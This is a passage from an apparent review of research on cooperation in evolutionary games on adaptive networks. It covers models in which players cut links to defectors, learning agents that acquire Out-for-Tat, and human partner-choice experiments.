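| A cooperator earns | R × φCC | S × φCD |
| A defector earns | T × φCD | P × φDD |

Here φCC, φCD and φDD are the shares of cooperator-cooperator, cooperator-defector and defector-defector links that are active. Strategies change as they would in a well-mixed population that plays a game with these four payoffs, and this new game need not be a prisoner's dilemma.

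A single defector in a large population of cooperators earns TφCD from each of them, and they earn RφCC from each other. Cooperation therefore resists invasion if

R × φCC > T × φCD.

Defectors still get more out of each meeting with a cooperator, but they get fewer meetings.

#### The tipping point

Suppose R = 1, S = −1, T = 2 and P = 0, with active shares of 0.9 for links between cooperators and 0.3 for mixed links. The condition holds, since 0.9 exceeds 0.6. If x is the share of cooperators in the population, then

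a cooperator earns 0.9x − 0.3(1 − x) = 1.2x − 0.3, and

a defector earns 0.6x.

Cooperators and defectors earn the same at x = 0.5. Above that value, cooperators earn more and increase, and below it they earn less and decrease. For example, a cooperator earns 0.42 and a defector 0.36 at x = 0.6, while a cooperator earns 0.18 and a defector 0.24 at x = 0.4.

These payoffs are those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. For that game, Pacheco and colleagues write the condition as

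r > c/b, where r = (φCC − φCD)/φCC.

In the example, r is 2/3 and c/b is 1/2. The inequality has the same form as Hamilton's rule in biology, under which helping a relative can evolve if the relatedness exceeds c/b. Here r measures how much more often cooperators meet each other than they meet defectors. The tipping point is at

x = (1 − r)c / (r(b − c)).

Fast linking can thus protect existing cooperation, but it does not explain how cooperation starts. A lone cooperator can link only to defectors, and those links give it a negative payoff. Defectors get nothing from each other, so the cooperator does worse than they do, however briefly its links last. Santos and colleagues started with half the players cooperating, so their simulations also do not show that a few cooperators could take over.

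The snowdrift game has no such obstacle, because a cooperator among defectors earns more than they do. Pacheco and colleagues found that even one cooperator can take over the whole population in this game if r exceeds c/(2b).

#### Short lifetimes are not always enough

The lifetimes in these examples are assumptions. Pacheco and colleagues also tried making the lifetime of a link proportional to the average payoff of its two players. In the donation game, a mixed link then lasts half as long as a link between cooperators, and a link between defectors disappears at once. From their formula for r, cooperation resists invasion only if

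b/c > 2 + θ, where θ = φCC/(1 − φCC).

The ratio b/c has to exceed about 2.1 if 10 per cent of the possible links between cooperators are active, and 11 if 90 per cent are. Cutting the link between a cooperator and a defector achieves little where links form very readily, because the pair soon reconnects, so cutting helps most where new links form slowly.

Pacheco and colleagues checked the theory in simulations with 100 players. At the start, all players were linked to each other and half of them cooperated, which was above the calculated tipping point of a little over a third. As expected, cooperators almost always won when links changed fast and almost never when they changed slowly. Results were intermediate only when the ratio of the strategy time scale to the linking time scale was between 0.01 and 0.1. The calculation for fast linking therefore remained accurate even when links changed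 more slowly than strategies.

That ratio is defined like W, but the critical W of about 4 is far higher. The two models differ in their payoffs, the number of players, how players choose whom to copy and how much of the network changes in one step, so W has no universal critical value. Pacheco and colleagues set the link lifetimes themselves, so the calculations do not show that players would acquire the habit of cutting links to defectors, or that people behave this way.

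### Too much rewiring

In the model of Santos and colleagues, rewiring faster than the critical rate did not harm cooperation. In a model that Fu and colleagues introduced in 2009, however, an intermediate rate of switching partners can be best for cooperation. In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma games coevolving on adaptive networks*, Lee, Malik and Mucha (2017) simulated the Fu model again with 1,000 players and 5,000 links, mostly averaging over 1,000 runs.

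Each step begins with a random link between a cooperator and a defector. With probability w, one player copies the other according to the Fermi rule, which compares their accumulated payoffs. Selection is so strong that the lower earner almost always copies the higher earner. With probability 1 − w, the cooperator instead drops the defector and links to a random player. The process ends when no links between cooperators and defectors remain.

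The payoffs are T = 1 + u, R = 1, P = u and S = 0, where u = c/b. This is the donation game with c added to every payoff and the result divided by b. Adding c matters when nodes have different degrees, because defectors then earn u from each other and a cooperator loses nothing from a link to a defector.

| u | b/c | What happens as copying becomes more frequent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | cooperators come to dominate |
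| 0.2 | 5 | cooperation first rises, then collapses when about 40% of steps are copying |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | cooperation falls and reaches zero when about 10% of steps are copying |

If players only switch partners, nobody changes strategy, and the population keeps the 50 per cent of cooperators it began with. Some copying is needed to convert defectors. Each time a cooperator drops a defector, the defector loses the payoff from that link, and the cooperator can look for a cooperating partner instead. After losing enough links, the defector has a lower payoff than a cooperating neighbour and copies it. But if players copy before defectors have lost many links, defectors still have higher payoffs and cooperators copy them. At u = 0.5, cooperators survived when one step in ten was copying but died out when three in ten were.

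The best rate therefore depends on the payoffs. At u = 0.8, cooperation was highest with no copying at all, so the "best" rate there only preserved the initial mixture and did not promote cooperation.

The two models probably give different results for fast rewiring because they end differently. In Fu and colleagues' model, the network can split into one group of cooperators and one of defectors, after which nothing can change. The faster cooperators cut their links to defectors, the sooner this happens and the more defectors remain unconverted. In Santos and colleagues' model, the network stays connected, defectors also keep rewiring, and cooperators have further chances to convert them.

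Fu and colleagues' rule also treats cooperators and defectors less equally, because only cooperators can leave a partner. In a variant that Lee and colleagues also studied, defectors can leave each other. A run then ends either with every defector isolated and every link joining two cooperators, or with no cooperators left.

Final cooperation depended on the starting mixture in the simulations, as it does in Pacheco and colleagues' calculation. As Lee and colleagues raised the initial share of defectors, final cooperation declined gradually and then dropped abruptly to zero. With more copying, the drop came at a smaller initial share of defectors. An approximation based on counting pairs of neighbours, which Fu and colleagues had used, predicted that cooperation would collapse at much lower values of u than it did in the simulations. A more detailed approximation that also tracks each player's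 degree and number of defecting neighbours came much closer, although it too wrongly predicted that cooperators would die out at u = 0.5 and w = 0.1.

### Where players can look for new partners

Players in Fu and colleagues' model can link to anyone. In *Coevolution of Cooperation and Partner Rewiring Range in Spatial Social Networks*, Khoo, Fu and Pauls (2016) tested what happens if players can only form new links nearby. They placed 400 players on a square lattice and measured distance in steps along it. Each player started with 12 partners, all within two steps. Its links to its four nearest neighbours were permanent, but it could rewire the other eight.

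Players choose partners by reputation, the number of past rounds in which a player cooperated. A player who switches drops the replaceable partner with the lowest reputation. In the main comparison, it then links to the player with the highest reputation within its search range with probability 0.1, and otherwise to a random player in that range. Local players search up to distance 3 without losing payoff, while global players search the whole lattice and lose 0.2 in payoff per search. In this comparison, b/c was 10 (u = 0.1), and players were as likely to switch partners as to compare strategies.

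Cooperation took over when all players searched globally, but when they all searched locally, it rose at first and failed in the long run. Khoo and colleagues attribute the failure to a limit on how many partners a cooperator can have. Each player has only 24 others within distance 3, so no cooperator can have more than 24 partners under local search. Global search lets some cooperators attract partners from anywhere and become hubs.

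The plot shows only one run for each condition, which is weak evidence for a general rule. However, the researchers found the same pattern when the new partner had to agree to the link. The permanent links may also contribute to the failure of local rewiring, since a cooperator can never leave a defector next to it. But global players have the same permanent links, so these links alone cannot explain the difference.

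Players in the model of Santos and colleagues also rewired locally, in the sense that they linked to neighbours of their old partners, and cooperation flourished. But distance in that model is measured along the network, so it changes as players rewire. Each link a popular cooperator gains makes it easier to reach, and no geographical limit stops it from gaining more. The results are compatible if capping the number of partners harms cooperation and preferring nearby partners does not.

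#### When search range can spread too

Khoo and colleagues then let players copy a neighbour's search range together with its strategy. Starting from equal numbers of local and global players, cooperation succeeded again. Cooperators who searched globally did best when players switched often and u was low.

Better information about reputation raised cooperation overall, but the share of global cooperators peaked when a search found the best available partner only 15 per cent of the time. When searches succeeded 50 per cent of the time, global cooperators first drove out the defectors, and local cooperators then replaced them. Distant links were important in these runs for establishing cooperation but not for maintaining it, because once most neighbours were cooperators, a long search was no longer worth the reduction in payoff.

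### Limits on the number of partners

Real players can maintain only a limited number of partnerships, however widely they search. In *Edge Games*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to choose partners under such a limit, for example among delivery drones that can each exchange goods with only a few others. They treated the links themselves as the players. A cooperating link represents an active partnership, and a defecting link represents an unused connection.

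Each link belongs to two public goods groups, each made up of all the links at one of its end nodes. It contributes 1 to both groups or to neither. On a network where every node has k links, it gets back r/k from each contribution, where r is now the factor that multiplies the common pot. Contributing therefore raises its payoff if r > k. On networks with unequal degrees, it is enough for r to exceed the highest degree.

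To limit the number of partners, Wu and colleagues cancel all returns in a group with too many cooperating links. If a link between an overloaded node and one with spare capacity cooperates, it loses 1 at the first node and gains r/k − 1 at the second, so it gains overall if r exceeds 2k. Links then keep cooperating and nodes become overloaded. When r is between k and 2k, the process settles on a workable set of partnerships.

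This solves a coordination problem rather than a social dilemma. When r exceeds k, a link gains from its own contribution whatever the others do, and the model has no exploiters to leave. It therefore cannot show whether letting players choose their partners protects cooperators in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Links that respond to degrees of cooperation

In the other models, players either cooperate or defect. In *Mean-field imitation dynamics on fast assortative networks*, Russell, Nugent and Bara (2026) let each player cooperate to some degree between 0 and 1. Links become stronger or weaker rather than being cut. If links adjust much faster than strategies, the strength of a link is the average cooperation level of the two players. It is 1 between full cooperators, 0.5 between a full cooperator and a full defector, and 0 between full defectors.

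With only full cooperators and full defectors, Pacheco and colleagues' formula can be applied to these strengths. It gives r = 0.5, so cooperation resists invasion if b/c exceeds 2. Russell and colleagues found a higher threshold of 3, which follows from the option of cooperating slightly less than others do. In a large population where everyone else cooperates at level m, a player at level x earns, per other player,

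(x + m)/2 × (bm − cx).

The first factor is the strength of the player's links, and the second is the player's earnings per unit of strength. Cooperating a little more strengthens the links but costs more on each. Starting from x = m, it raises the payoff only if b > 3c. For instance, at m = 0.5 and c = 1, moving from x = 0.5 to x = 0.6 raises the payoff from 0.75 to 0.77 if b = 4, but lowers it from 0.375 to 0.358 if b = 2.5. Small reductions in cooperation are harder to deter than full defection, because a full defector loses half the strength of its links to full cooperators, whereas a player that cooperates slightly less loses very little.

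Russell and colleagues start with one group of full cooperators and one of full defectors, and prove that average cooperation never falls if b is at least 3c and the cooperators' initial share is at least c/(b − c). This minimum share is the tipping point that Pacheco and colleagues' formula gives for r = 0.5. It is one half at b/c = 3 and a quarter at b/c = 5. The proof also sets an upper limit on the initial share, although having more cooperators would not make cooperation less profitable.

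Because players move gradually towards each other's levels, the population eventually settles on a single level of cooperation. Above both thresholds, this level approaches full cooperation as selection becomes stronger. Even if payoffs have no influence, a population that starts half and half ends up at a cooperation level of 0.61 rather than 0.5, because strongly linked cooperators have more influence on others. Perc and Szolnoki's warning applies especially to this last effect, since Russell and colleagues built the preference for cooperators into the links.

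Without noise, players cannot reach a level of cooperation outside the range in which they started, so Russell and colleagues added small random changes to the strategies. In a simulated population of 11 players with b/c = 4, the players first converged and then drifted towards more cooperation. Once all players are at a similar level, a random step up makes a player better connected, and others follow. On a fixed network with equally strong links between all players, they drifted towards defection.

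The proofs do not yet cover this behaviour. Russell and colleagues prove that a steady distribution of cooperation levels exists when the variance of the noise is above 4, and that it is unique at some higher variance, but their simulation of a large population used a variance of 0.01.

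## How the habit of leaving defectors evolves or is learned

The rewiring models described so far have a built-in rule for leaving defectors, so they cannot show whether self-interested players would come to follow it. Researchers have tested this with models in which players differ in how readily they leave and copy this trait from one another, as they copy game strategies. In other models, each player learns by trial and error which links are worth keeping.

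### Readiness to leave as a trait that spreads

Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2008), in *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties*, added one trait to the model of *Cooperation Prevails*, in which players contest links to defectors. Each player has a willingness to act, η, between 0 and 1. When the simulation picks a link that at least one player wants to leave, each of the two joins the contest with a probability equal to its own η. If both join, the Fermi formula decides the winner as before. If only one joins, it gets its way, and if neither does, the link stays. Player A therefore gets its way with probability

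ηA × ηB × p + ηA × (1 − ηB),

where p is A's chance of winning a contest. Suppose A is a cooperator with η = 0.8 who wants to leave a defector, B, with η = 0.3. If p = 0.5, A leaves with probability 0.12 + 0.56 = 0.68. If B's η were 1, the probability would be only 0.4. So η is more than a readiness to leave, because a defector with a high η also holds on to cooperators who try to get away.

The researchers first fixed η for each strategy. They used 1,000 players with an average of 30 links, donation-game payoffs, β = 0.005 and W = 2.5, where W is the number of rewiring attempts per strategy update. Lowering the defectors' η helped cooperators take over, while lowering the cooperators' η made this harder. But even cooperators with η = 0 did better against defectors with η = 1 than they did on a network that never changed. Van Segbroeck and colleagues attribute this to the defectors' search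 for new partners, which gives players unequal numbers of links. Zimmermann and colleagues had also found that cooperation rose when only defectors could drop each other.

In the main experiment, η started at random values and players copied it along with a neighbour's strategy. W was 5. The results depended on the temptation T:

| T | b/c | Who usually won | η among winning cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
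| below 1.8 | above 2.25 | cooperators | hardly changed |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 2.25 to 1.9 | either side | rose strongly |
| above 2.1 | below 1.9 | defectors | (few wins) |

Among winning defectors, η rose at every T, though less at high T. Once cooperators dominate, there are few links anybody wants to cut, so a high η brings no advantage. A defector is never satisfied with another defector, so its η matters as long as there are cooperators to find.

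These figures describe only the winners, because the researchers measured cooperators' η in runs that ended in full cooperation and defectors' η in runs that ended in full defection. Defectors rarely win at low T, and when they did, it may have been because they happened to be unusually quick. That would explain at least part of the rise in their η.

Van Segbroeck and colleagues conclude that loyalty is a disadvantage for both individuals and the group, but this reads η too broadly. Players in the model never cut links between two cooperators, so only loyalty to defectors can vary, and when T was below 1.8, selection did little to remove even that. *The coevolution of loyalty and cooperation* (2009), by the same group, gives a more careful account, in which defectors lose all commitment to their partners, while cooperators become less loyal only when competition with defectors is fierce.

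### Several ways of responding to bad partners

In *Coevolution of Cooperation, Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*, Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2010) used the fast-linking framework of Pacheco and colleagues, which allows exact calculations. They found that cooperation increases overall when the population contains more ways of responding to bad partners, and extended this result from the prisoner's dilemma to all two-player social dilemmas.

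A rough calculation with the fast-linking formula suggests why variety among cooperators helps. Suppose 90 per cent of the possible links between cooperators are active, and 45 per cent of those between cooperators and defectors. Cooperation then resists invasion if b/c exceeds 2. If half the cooperators are slow to leave defectors, with 60 per cent of their possible links to defectors active, and half are quick, with 30 per cent active, the average is still 45 per cent. But the quick cooperators lose less to defectors and can replace the slow ones. A population of quick cooperators resists invasion if b/c exceeds 1.5.

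Changing links changes whom a player can copy as well as whom it earns from. According to *Selection pressure transforms the nature of social dilemmas in adaptive networks* (2011), changes in whom players can copy have little effect under strong selection but dominate under weak selection.

Linking habits can also evolve in ways that harm cooperation. In *Collapse and rescue of cooperation in evolving dynamic networks*, a population of cooperators makes random links attractive, and the tendency to form them grows until cooperation can no longer survive. Charging players for links can prevent this. With moderate or high charges, raising the benefit of cooperation first increased cooperation and then reduced it, because a larger benefit also makes random links more tempting. Players in Van Segbroeck and colleagues' model could not evolve this way because their network had a fixed number of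 links.

### Players who learn from their own rewards

In reinforcement learning, a player adjusts its behaviour by trial and error. It keeps an estimate, called a Q-value, of how much reward each action brings in each situation it can recognise. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes tries another, and then moves the Q-value of the action it took towards the reward it received. With a learning rate of 0.05, for example, a reward of 1 raises a Q-value of 0 to 0.05.

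In three studies, players learn which links to keep. In *To Promote Full Cooperation in Social Dilemmas, Agents Need to Unlearn Loyalty* (Leung, Lenaerts and Turrini, 2024), they learn only this and still copy game strategies by the Fermi rule. *Co-Learning of Strategy and Structure Achieves Full Cooperation in Complex Networks* (Fan, Leung and Turrini, 2025) removes copying, so players must also learn whether to cooperate. *Q-Learning—Driven Adaptive Rewiring for Cooperative Control in Heterogeneous Networks* (Weng and Lee, 2025) does the same on networks with hubs.

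| | Leung and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Weng and Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players | 1,000 with 30 links on average | 100, all linked at first | 50,000 with 4 links on average |
| T and S, scaled to R = 1 and P = 0 | 2 and −1 | 1.67 and −0.33 | at most 1.3 and −0.3 |
| What a player sees before cutting | the partner's strategy | the partner's last move | how many of the two cooperated |
| Links it may cut | any but its last | any but its last | links to a partner who defected while it cooperated |
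| Reward for the decision | payoff from the link that results | all its game payoffs in the rest of the episode | payoffs collected between rewiring decisions |
| Comparison | fixed network, and an imposed rule | no changes to links | random cutting, and a simpler learner |

### Learning which links to keep

In the model of Leung and colleagues, a link disappears if either player wants to cut it, so a defector cannot stop a cooperator from leaving. One of the two players, chosen at random, then gets a new link to a random player, and the other gets a reward of 0.

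The payoffs show what a player should learn. With T = 2, S = −1 and half the population cooperating, a player whose partner wants to stay can expect these rewards:

| Player | Partner | Keep the link | Cut the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| cooperator | cooperator | 1 | 0 |
| cooperator | defector | −1 | 0 |
| defector | cooperator | 2 | 0.5 |
| defector | defector | 0 | 0.5 |

Both types of player do best by keeping cooperators and cutting defectors, a rule known as Out-for-Tat. In the simulations, more than 90 per cent of players learned it within the first 200,000 of a million steps. At W = 4, each player would make about 320 link decisions in that time.

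Santos and colleagues built a preference for leaving defectors into the model in *Cooperation Prevails*, but the learners here developed it without anyone imposing it. They did not learn to settle conflicts over links by comparing payoffs, as players in that model do. Leung and colleagues think it is far from clear that players could learn a rule that compares their payoffs with those of others.

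Learning the rule did not guarantee cooperation. On a fixed network (W = 0), defectors won the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose with W until everybody cooperated, which took a higher W when players had more links. Almost everyone used Out-for-Tat where cooperators won, but where defectors won, the population ended as a mixture of Out-for-Tat and a rule of always staying.

Leung and colleagues explain the second rule by the risk of leaving. When most players defect, a new partner will probably defect too, and the player who leaves may end up worse off. But with these payoffs a defector cannot lose by leaving another defector, because it earns 0 from the old partner and either 0 or 2 from a new one. A more likely reason is that once almost everyone defects, staying and leaving both earn close to nothing, so players have little to learn from. If so, loyalty is more a result of failed cooperation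 than the obstacle to cooperation that the paper's title suggests.

When Out-for-Tat was imposed from the start, cooperation succeeded at lower values of W than when individuals had to learn it, and this difference widened as the number of links grew. At very high W, however, cooperation fell under the imposed rule. Cooperators had left defectors so quickly that some defectors remained in isolated pairs, where they had no cooperator to copy and were not allowed to cut their last link.

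The habit of leaving defectors spreads much more readily through learning than through copying. At β = 0.005, a player who gains 1 by choosing a better partner raises the chance that a neighbour copies them only from 50 to 50.1 per cent. With the settings of Leung and colleagues, a learner whose estimates for two actions differ by 1 picks the better action 99.3 per cent of the time. This may be why Out-for-Tat spread among learners whatever the final outcome, while η rose among cooperators in the model of Van Segbroeck and colleagues only in a narrow range of T. In line with this, cooperation increased when learners followed their estimates more closely, and decreased when payoffs had more influence on copying.

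The rule players learn also depends on the game. In the stag hunt, where cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator (R > T > P > S), players learned Out-for-Tat and all cooperated at W = 8. In the snowdrift game, the rule of always staying became common as the payoffs grew more extreme, and cooperation settled at about 80 per cent. At T = 2 and S = 1, a cooperator earns 1 from any partner, so it gains nothing by cutting a link and risks ending up with nothing.

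### Learning to cooperate as well

In Fan and colleagues' model, players start with no preference for any action. They play 1,500 games per episode, about 30 each, and between games randomly chosen pairs may change their links. Either player can cut a link, but both must agree to form one. A player doesn't know how a stranger behaves, so its decision about a stranger depends only on its own last move. Cutting or forming a link brings no direct reward, and players learn its value from the games that follow.

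With as many linking steps as games, the simulations passed through four stages:

1. By episode 500, most players had learned to defect.
2. By episode 7,000, Out-for-Tat was spreading, together with a habit of accepting any new link.
3. By episode 10,000, many players had learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating with partners whose last move was to cooperate and defecting against the others.
4. After that, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation took over. More than 80 per cent of players cooperated by episode 20,000, and eventually all did.

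When players could not change their links, cooperation stayed below 20 per cent, even though players could still learn tit-for-tat. Fan and colleagues argue that tit-for-tat is hard to learn because its benefits come later than those of leaving a defector. Leaving protects cooperators from exploitation long enough for them to discover tit-for-tat, which then lowers the earnings of the remaining defectors.

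These players learned Out-for-Tat without copying anyone, but it was not the only rule that sustained cooperation. In *Cooperation Prevails*, a cooperator cooperates with all its neighbours and can protect itself only by leaving, whereas in this model it can also refuse to cooperate with a defector. Testing a version with changeable links but no tit-for-tat would show whether leaving is enough by itself to sustain cooperation. Learning was also slow, as an average player had taken part in about 600,000 games by episode 20,000.

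### Learning to rewire on networks with hubs

Weng and Lee gave each player a separate set of Q-values for every neighbour, so the player could cooperate with one neighbour and defect against another. Every RC rounds, a player who had cooperated with a defecting neighbour could decide whether to replace that link, so a low RC means frequent rewiring. In the full model, players who mostly cooperated looked for new partners who did the same, and players who mostly defected looked for other defectors.

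Much of the rule is thus built in. Defectors can never leave anybody, and cooperators can leave only defectors, as in the model of Fu and colleagues. Cooperators learn only whether to leave defectors. The preference for similar partners is the kind of assumption that Perc and Szolnoki warn against.

The payoffs also made cooperation easy. They were T = 1 + D and S = −D, with D between 0 and 0.3. This is the donation game with b/c = 1 + 1/D, so b/c was at least 4.3, compared with 2 in the prisoner's dilemma of Leung and colleagues. When players made rewiring decisions every round, more than 90 per cent of moves were cooperative for most values of D up to about 0.18, or b/c = 6.6. Hubs cooperated fully. When players decided every 100 rounds, cooperation fell sharply once D exceeded 0.15, especially among players with few links. When they decided every 10,000 rounds, cooperation partly recovered,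 but only at low D.

The comparisons at D = 0.18 separate the choice of whom to leave from the choice of whom to join.

| How players decide to cut | How they find a new partner | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | a cooperator, or a similar player | above 80% at every RC |
| Q-learning | at random | high, with a dip at RC = 100 |
| Bush–Mosteller learning | at random | moderate, with a dip at intermediate RC |
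| with probability 0.1 | a cooperator | almost complete at RC = 1, lower as RC rises |
| with probability 0.1 | at random | the baseline, lower than all of the above at low RC |

Bush–Mosteller learning is a simpler method that does not estimate future rewards. A player becomes more likely to repeat a decision if the payoff met the player's expectations. Learning when to cut links helped, since Q-learning worked better than random cutting when new partners were random in both cases. But when players rewired in every round, choosing cooperators as new partners produced almost full cooperation, even if players did not learn whom to leave. Learning whom to leave mattered more when players could rarely rewire.

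### Speed and information

In *Cooperation Prevails* and in the model of Leung and colleagues, faster rewiring increased cooperation until it was complete. When players also learned their game moves, cooperation was lowest at an intermediate rewiring speed. Fan and colleagues found full cooperation when there was at least one linking step for every five games. Cooperation fell to about 40 per cent with between one and six linking steps per 100 games, then rose to about 95 per cent with one per 1,000.

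The high cooperation at the slowest speed probably has little to do with leaving defectors in particular. Players in this model can delete links without replacing them, and at that speed the network became very sparse, which by itself tends to favour cooperation. Deleting links at random until the network was equally sparse would test this, but Fan and colleagues did not run this control. Sparseness is a less likely explanation for the similar dip in Weng and Lee's results, because their players replace the links they cut. Weng and Lee suggest that players who seldom rewire have time to judge a partner's long-term value.

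The learners in all three studies get accurate information without losing any payoff for it, and none of the studies tested what happens when players misjudge a partner. In Leung and colleagues' model, players see a partner's actual strategy. In Fan and colleagues' model, they see the partner's last move, which may have been against somebody else, so they rely on a simple form of reputation rather than on their own experience. Weng and Lee's players judge current partners by their own games with them, but to find a cooperator they must also know how strangers have behaved. This is a lot to know in a network of 50,000, and the almost full cooperation with random cutting depended on it.

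## Experiments in which people can drop partners

Players in the models described so far copy high earners or learn slowly from their own payoffs. People remember who exploited them, can foresee that others may drop them, and change their behaviour within a few rounds, so dropping partners could affect their cooperation differently.

Most of the evidence comes from four experiments. *Co-evolution of behavior and social network structure promotes human cooperation* (Fehl, van der Post and Semmann, 2011) compared fixed networks with networks in which players could end a partnership. *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) also tested a network that the researchers reshuffled at random. *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating* (Wang, Suri and Watts, 2012) let players choose whom to drop and whom to approach.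 *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) tested nine rewiring rates. Players in the last three experiments came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market.

| | Fehl and colleagues | Rand and colleagues | Wang and colleagues | Shirado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | ten groups of 10 per condition | groups of about 20 | 108, in 94 games of 24 players | 1,529, in 90 groups of about 17 |
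| Rounds | 30 | 5 expected | 12 | 15 |
| T, R, P and S per link | €0.40, €0.25, €0 and −€0.10 | 100, 50, 0 and −50 points | 7, 4, 1 and −1 points, later 7, 4, −1 and −5 | 100, 50, 0 and −50 points |
| What players knew when deciding on a link | how the partner had treated them | the other player's last move | everyone's last five moves | the other player's last move |
| How new links form | at random | one player decides | both players agree | one player decides |
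| Link decisions per player | 1 per round | about 1 or 3 per round | from 1 in six rounds to 23 per round | from 0.4 to 8 per round |
| Controls | fixed network | fixed network, reshuffled network | fixed network | fixed network |
| Cooperation when links could change | 60% on average | stable at the faster rate only | mostly 80–100% until near the end | from 65%, steady at the best rate |

The four designs can be compared by the number of link decisions each player makes. In a group of 20, each player belongs to 19 pairs. If 30 per cent of pairs are selected after each round and one member of each selected pair decides, a player makes on average 19 × 0.3/2, or about three, decisions per round.

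### Chosen and random changes of partner

Of the four experiments, only that of Rand and colleagues had both a fixed and a reshuffled network, so it is the best test of whether choosing partners matters or any change of partners has the same effect. *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (Jordan, Rand and colleagues, 2013) describes the design in a later analysis of the same data.

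Each game began with 20 per cent of all possible links, which gave a player about four neighbours. In each round, a player made one choice for all neighbours, either paying 50 points per neighbour to give each of them 100 or paying nothing. This is the donation game with b/c = 2, the hardest case for cooperation among the payoffs that Santos and colleagues simulated. Players saw their neighbours' moves but not their earnings, so they could not copy the highest earner. After each round, the game continued with probability 0.8.

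In two of the four conditions, players could change their links. The researchers randomly selected 10 per cent of pairs after each round in one condition and 30 per cent in the other. One member of each selected pair learned the other's last move and could then cut their link or, if they had none, create one, without the other's consent. Of the remaining two conditions, one kept the network fixed and the other used a new random network in every round.

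Cooperation stayed high only in the 30 per cent condition. It declined in the fixed network, the reshuffled network and the 10 per cent condition. Players in the 30 per cent condition tended to cut links to defectors and form links to cooperators, so players who cooperated got better partners.

Changing partners at random therefore did not sustain cooperation. But the reshuffled network is an extreme control, because it also broke up partnerships between cooperators after every round. A closer control would have randomly replaced the same number of links as players in the 30 per cent condition changed by choice.

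Cooperation failed on the fixed network, where b/c = 2 and players had about four neighbours, as expected from the rule that the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c must exceed the number of neighbours k. Rand, Nowak and colleagues varied both b/c and k in *Static Network Structure Can Stabilize Human Cooperation*. Cooperation was high and stable on fixed networks when b/c exceeded k, and it decayed when b/c was no higher than k or when the researchers reshuffled the players. Dropping partners may therefore add little where people have few partners and cooperation brings large benefits.

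Other experiments on fixed networks were less encouraging. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed the behaviour of 400 people who played on a square lattice, either staying in fixed positions or changing positions after each interaction. They note that people in such experiments cooperate substantially less than models predict.

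### Avoiding defectors instead of dropping them

In an experiment by Fehl and colleagues, each player had three partners at a time and chose a separate move for each. Players could then end a partnership, and both players then received new random partners. Cooperation was significantly higher than in the fixed network. An earlier presentation of the work, *Self-organization & cooperative behaviour in dynamic social networks* (2010), reports average cooperation of 59.7 per cent in the changeable networks. The odds that a player would cut a link were about 32 times as high if the partner had defected. Links between cooperators lasted longest, and cooperators formed clusters although nobody could see the structure of the network.

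Wang and colleagues gave players much more control. After every one, three or six rounds, each player could cut links or propose new ones, up to a set total. Players could cut a link without their partner's consent but needed consent to form one. All players started with five partners, either in four closed groups of six or in a random network.

When players could change links after every round or every third round, cooperation mostly stayed between 80 and 100 per cent, then fell steeply towards the end. On the fixed networks it declined throughout.

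Only 10 per cent of the changes to links were deletions. Cooperators accepted about 40 per cent of proposals from defectors and rarely dropped those partners later. Wang and colleagues explain this by the payoffs. Cooperators gained 4 points per round by adding a cooperating partner but saved only 1 by dropping a defector, so they did better to use their limited number of changes to add partners. Defectors earned 1 point even from each other, so they had no reason to cut links. Cooperators separated themselves from defectors mainly by rejecting their proposals, and defectors added to the separation by proposing links to other defectors more than twice as often as to cooperators.

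In some games, almost everyone was linked to everyone else by round 4, so cooperators had nobody left to add and could have cut links without giving anything up. When a few players defected in later rounds, cooperators still responded by defecting instead of dropping those players, and defection spread.

The researchers then lowered the payoffs from links to defectors. A cooperator now lost 5 points when linked to a defector, and two linked defectors lost 1 point each. A cooperator gained more by dropping a defector than by adding a cooperating partner. Deletions rose to 22 per cent of changes. In seven of the nine games with changeable links, cooperation exceeded 90 per cent in nine of the twelve rounds.

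Wang and colleagues conclude that the absolute payoff of a link matters once players can cut it. Adding the same amount to all four payoffs leaves the dilemma unchanged in a fixed network, but it can affect whether a link is worth keeping if players can drop it. The comparison does not fully isolate this effect, because the dilemma changed too. With payoffs rescaled so that R = 1 and P = 0, the temptation T fell from 2 to 1.6, which makes cooperation easier, and S fell from −0.67 to −0.8, which makes it harder.

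Experience may also have contributed to the high cooperation rates. The 94 games had 2,256 places filled by only 108 people, so the average participant played about 21 games. The researchers randomised the order of conditions and accounted for experience in their statistics, but repeat players may still have learned to trust each other more than strangers would.

### How often should links change?

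Some models predict that rewiring promotes cooperation only above a threshold speed. The first two experiments seemed to give conflicting results on this. One link decision per round was enough in Fehl and colleagues' experiment, but about one per round was too few in Rand and colleagues' experiment.

Wang and colleagues found that one partner change every three rounds, or three in the whole game, was enough to raise cooperation significantly. Faster change raised it further, but by less and less, and they found no threshold. They attribute the large effect of so few changes to players' freedom to choose their partners and refuse unwanted ones.

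Shirado and colleagues, by contrast, found that links could change too fast to sustain cooperation. They used the same payoffs and one-sided decisions about links as Rand and colleagues, and allowed changes to 0, 5, 10, 30, 50, 70, 80, 90 or 100 per cent of pairs per round, with ten groups at each rate. About 65 per cent of players cooperated at the start. Cooperation remained relatively steady at 70 per cent but visibly declined at 0, 30 and 100 per cent.

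At low rates, players had few links and wanted more, so they accepted defectors too. This exposed cooperators to exploitation, and many of them stopped cooperating. Players became choosier as they gained partners, and at intermediate rates cooperators could cut links to defectors faster than defectors could create new ones. At 100 per cent, defectors could create links as fast as cooperators cut them, and cooperators who could not get rid of defectors defected in return.

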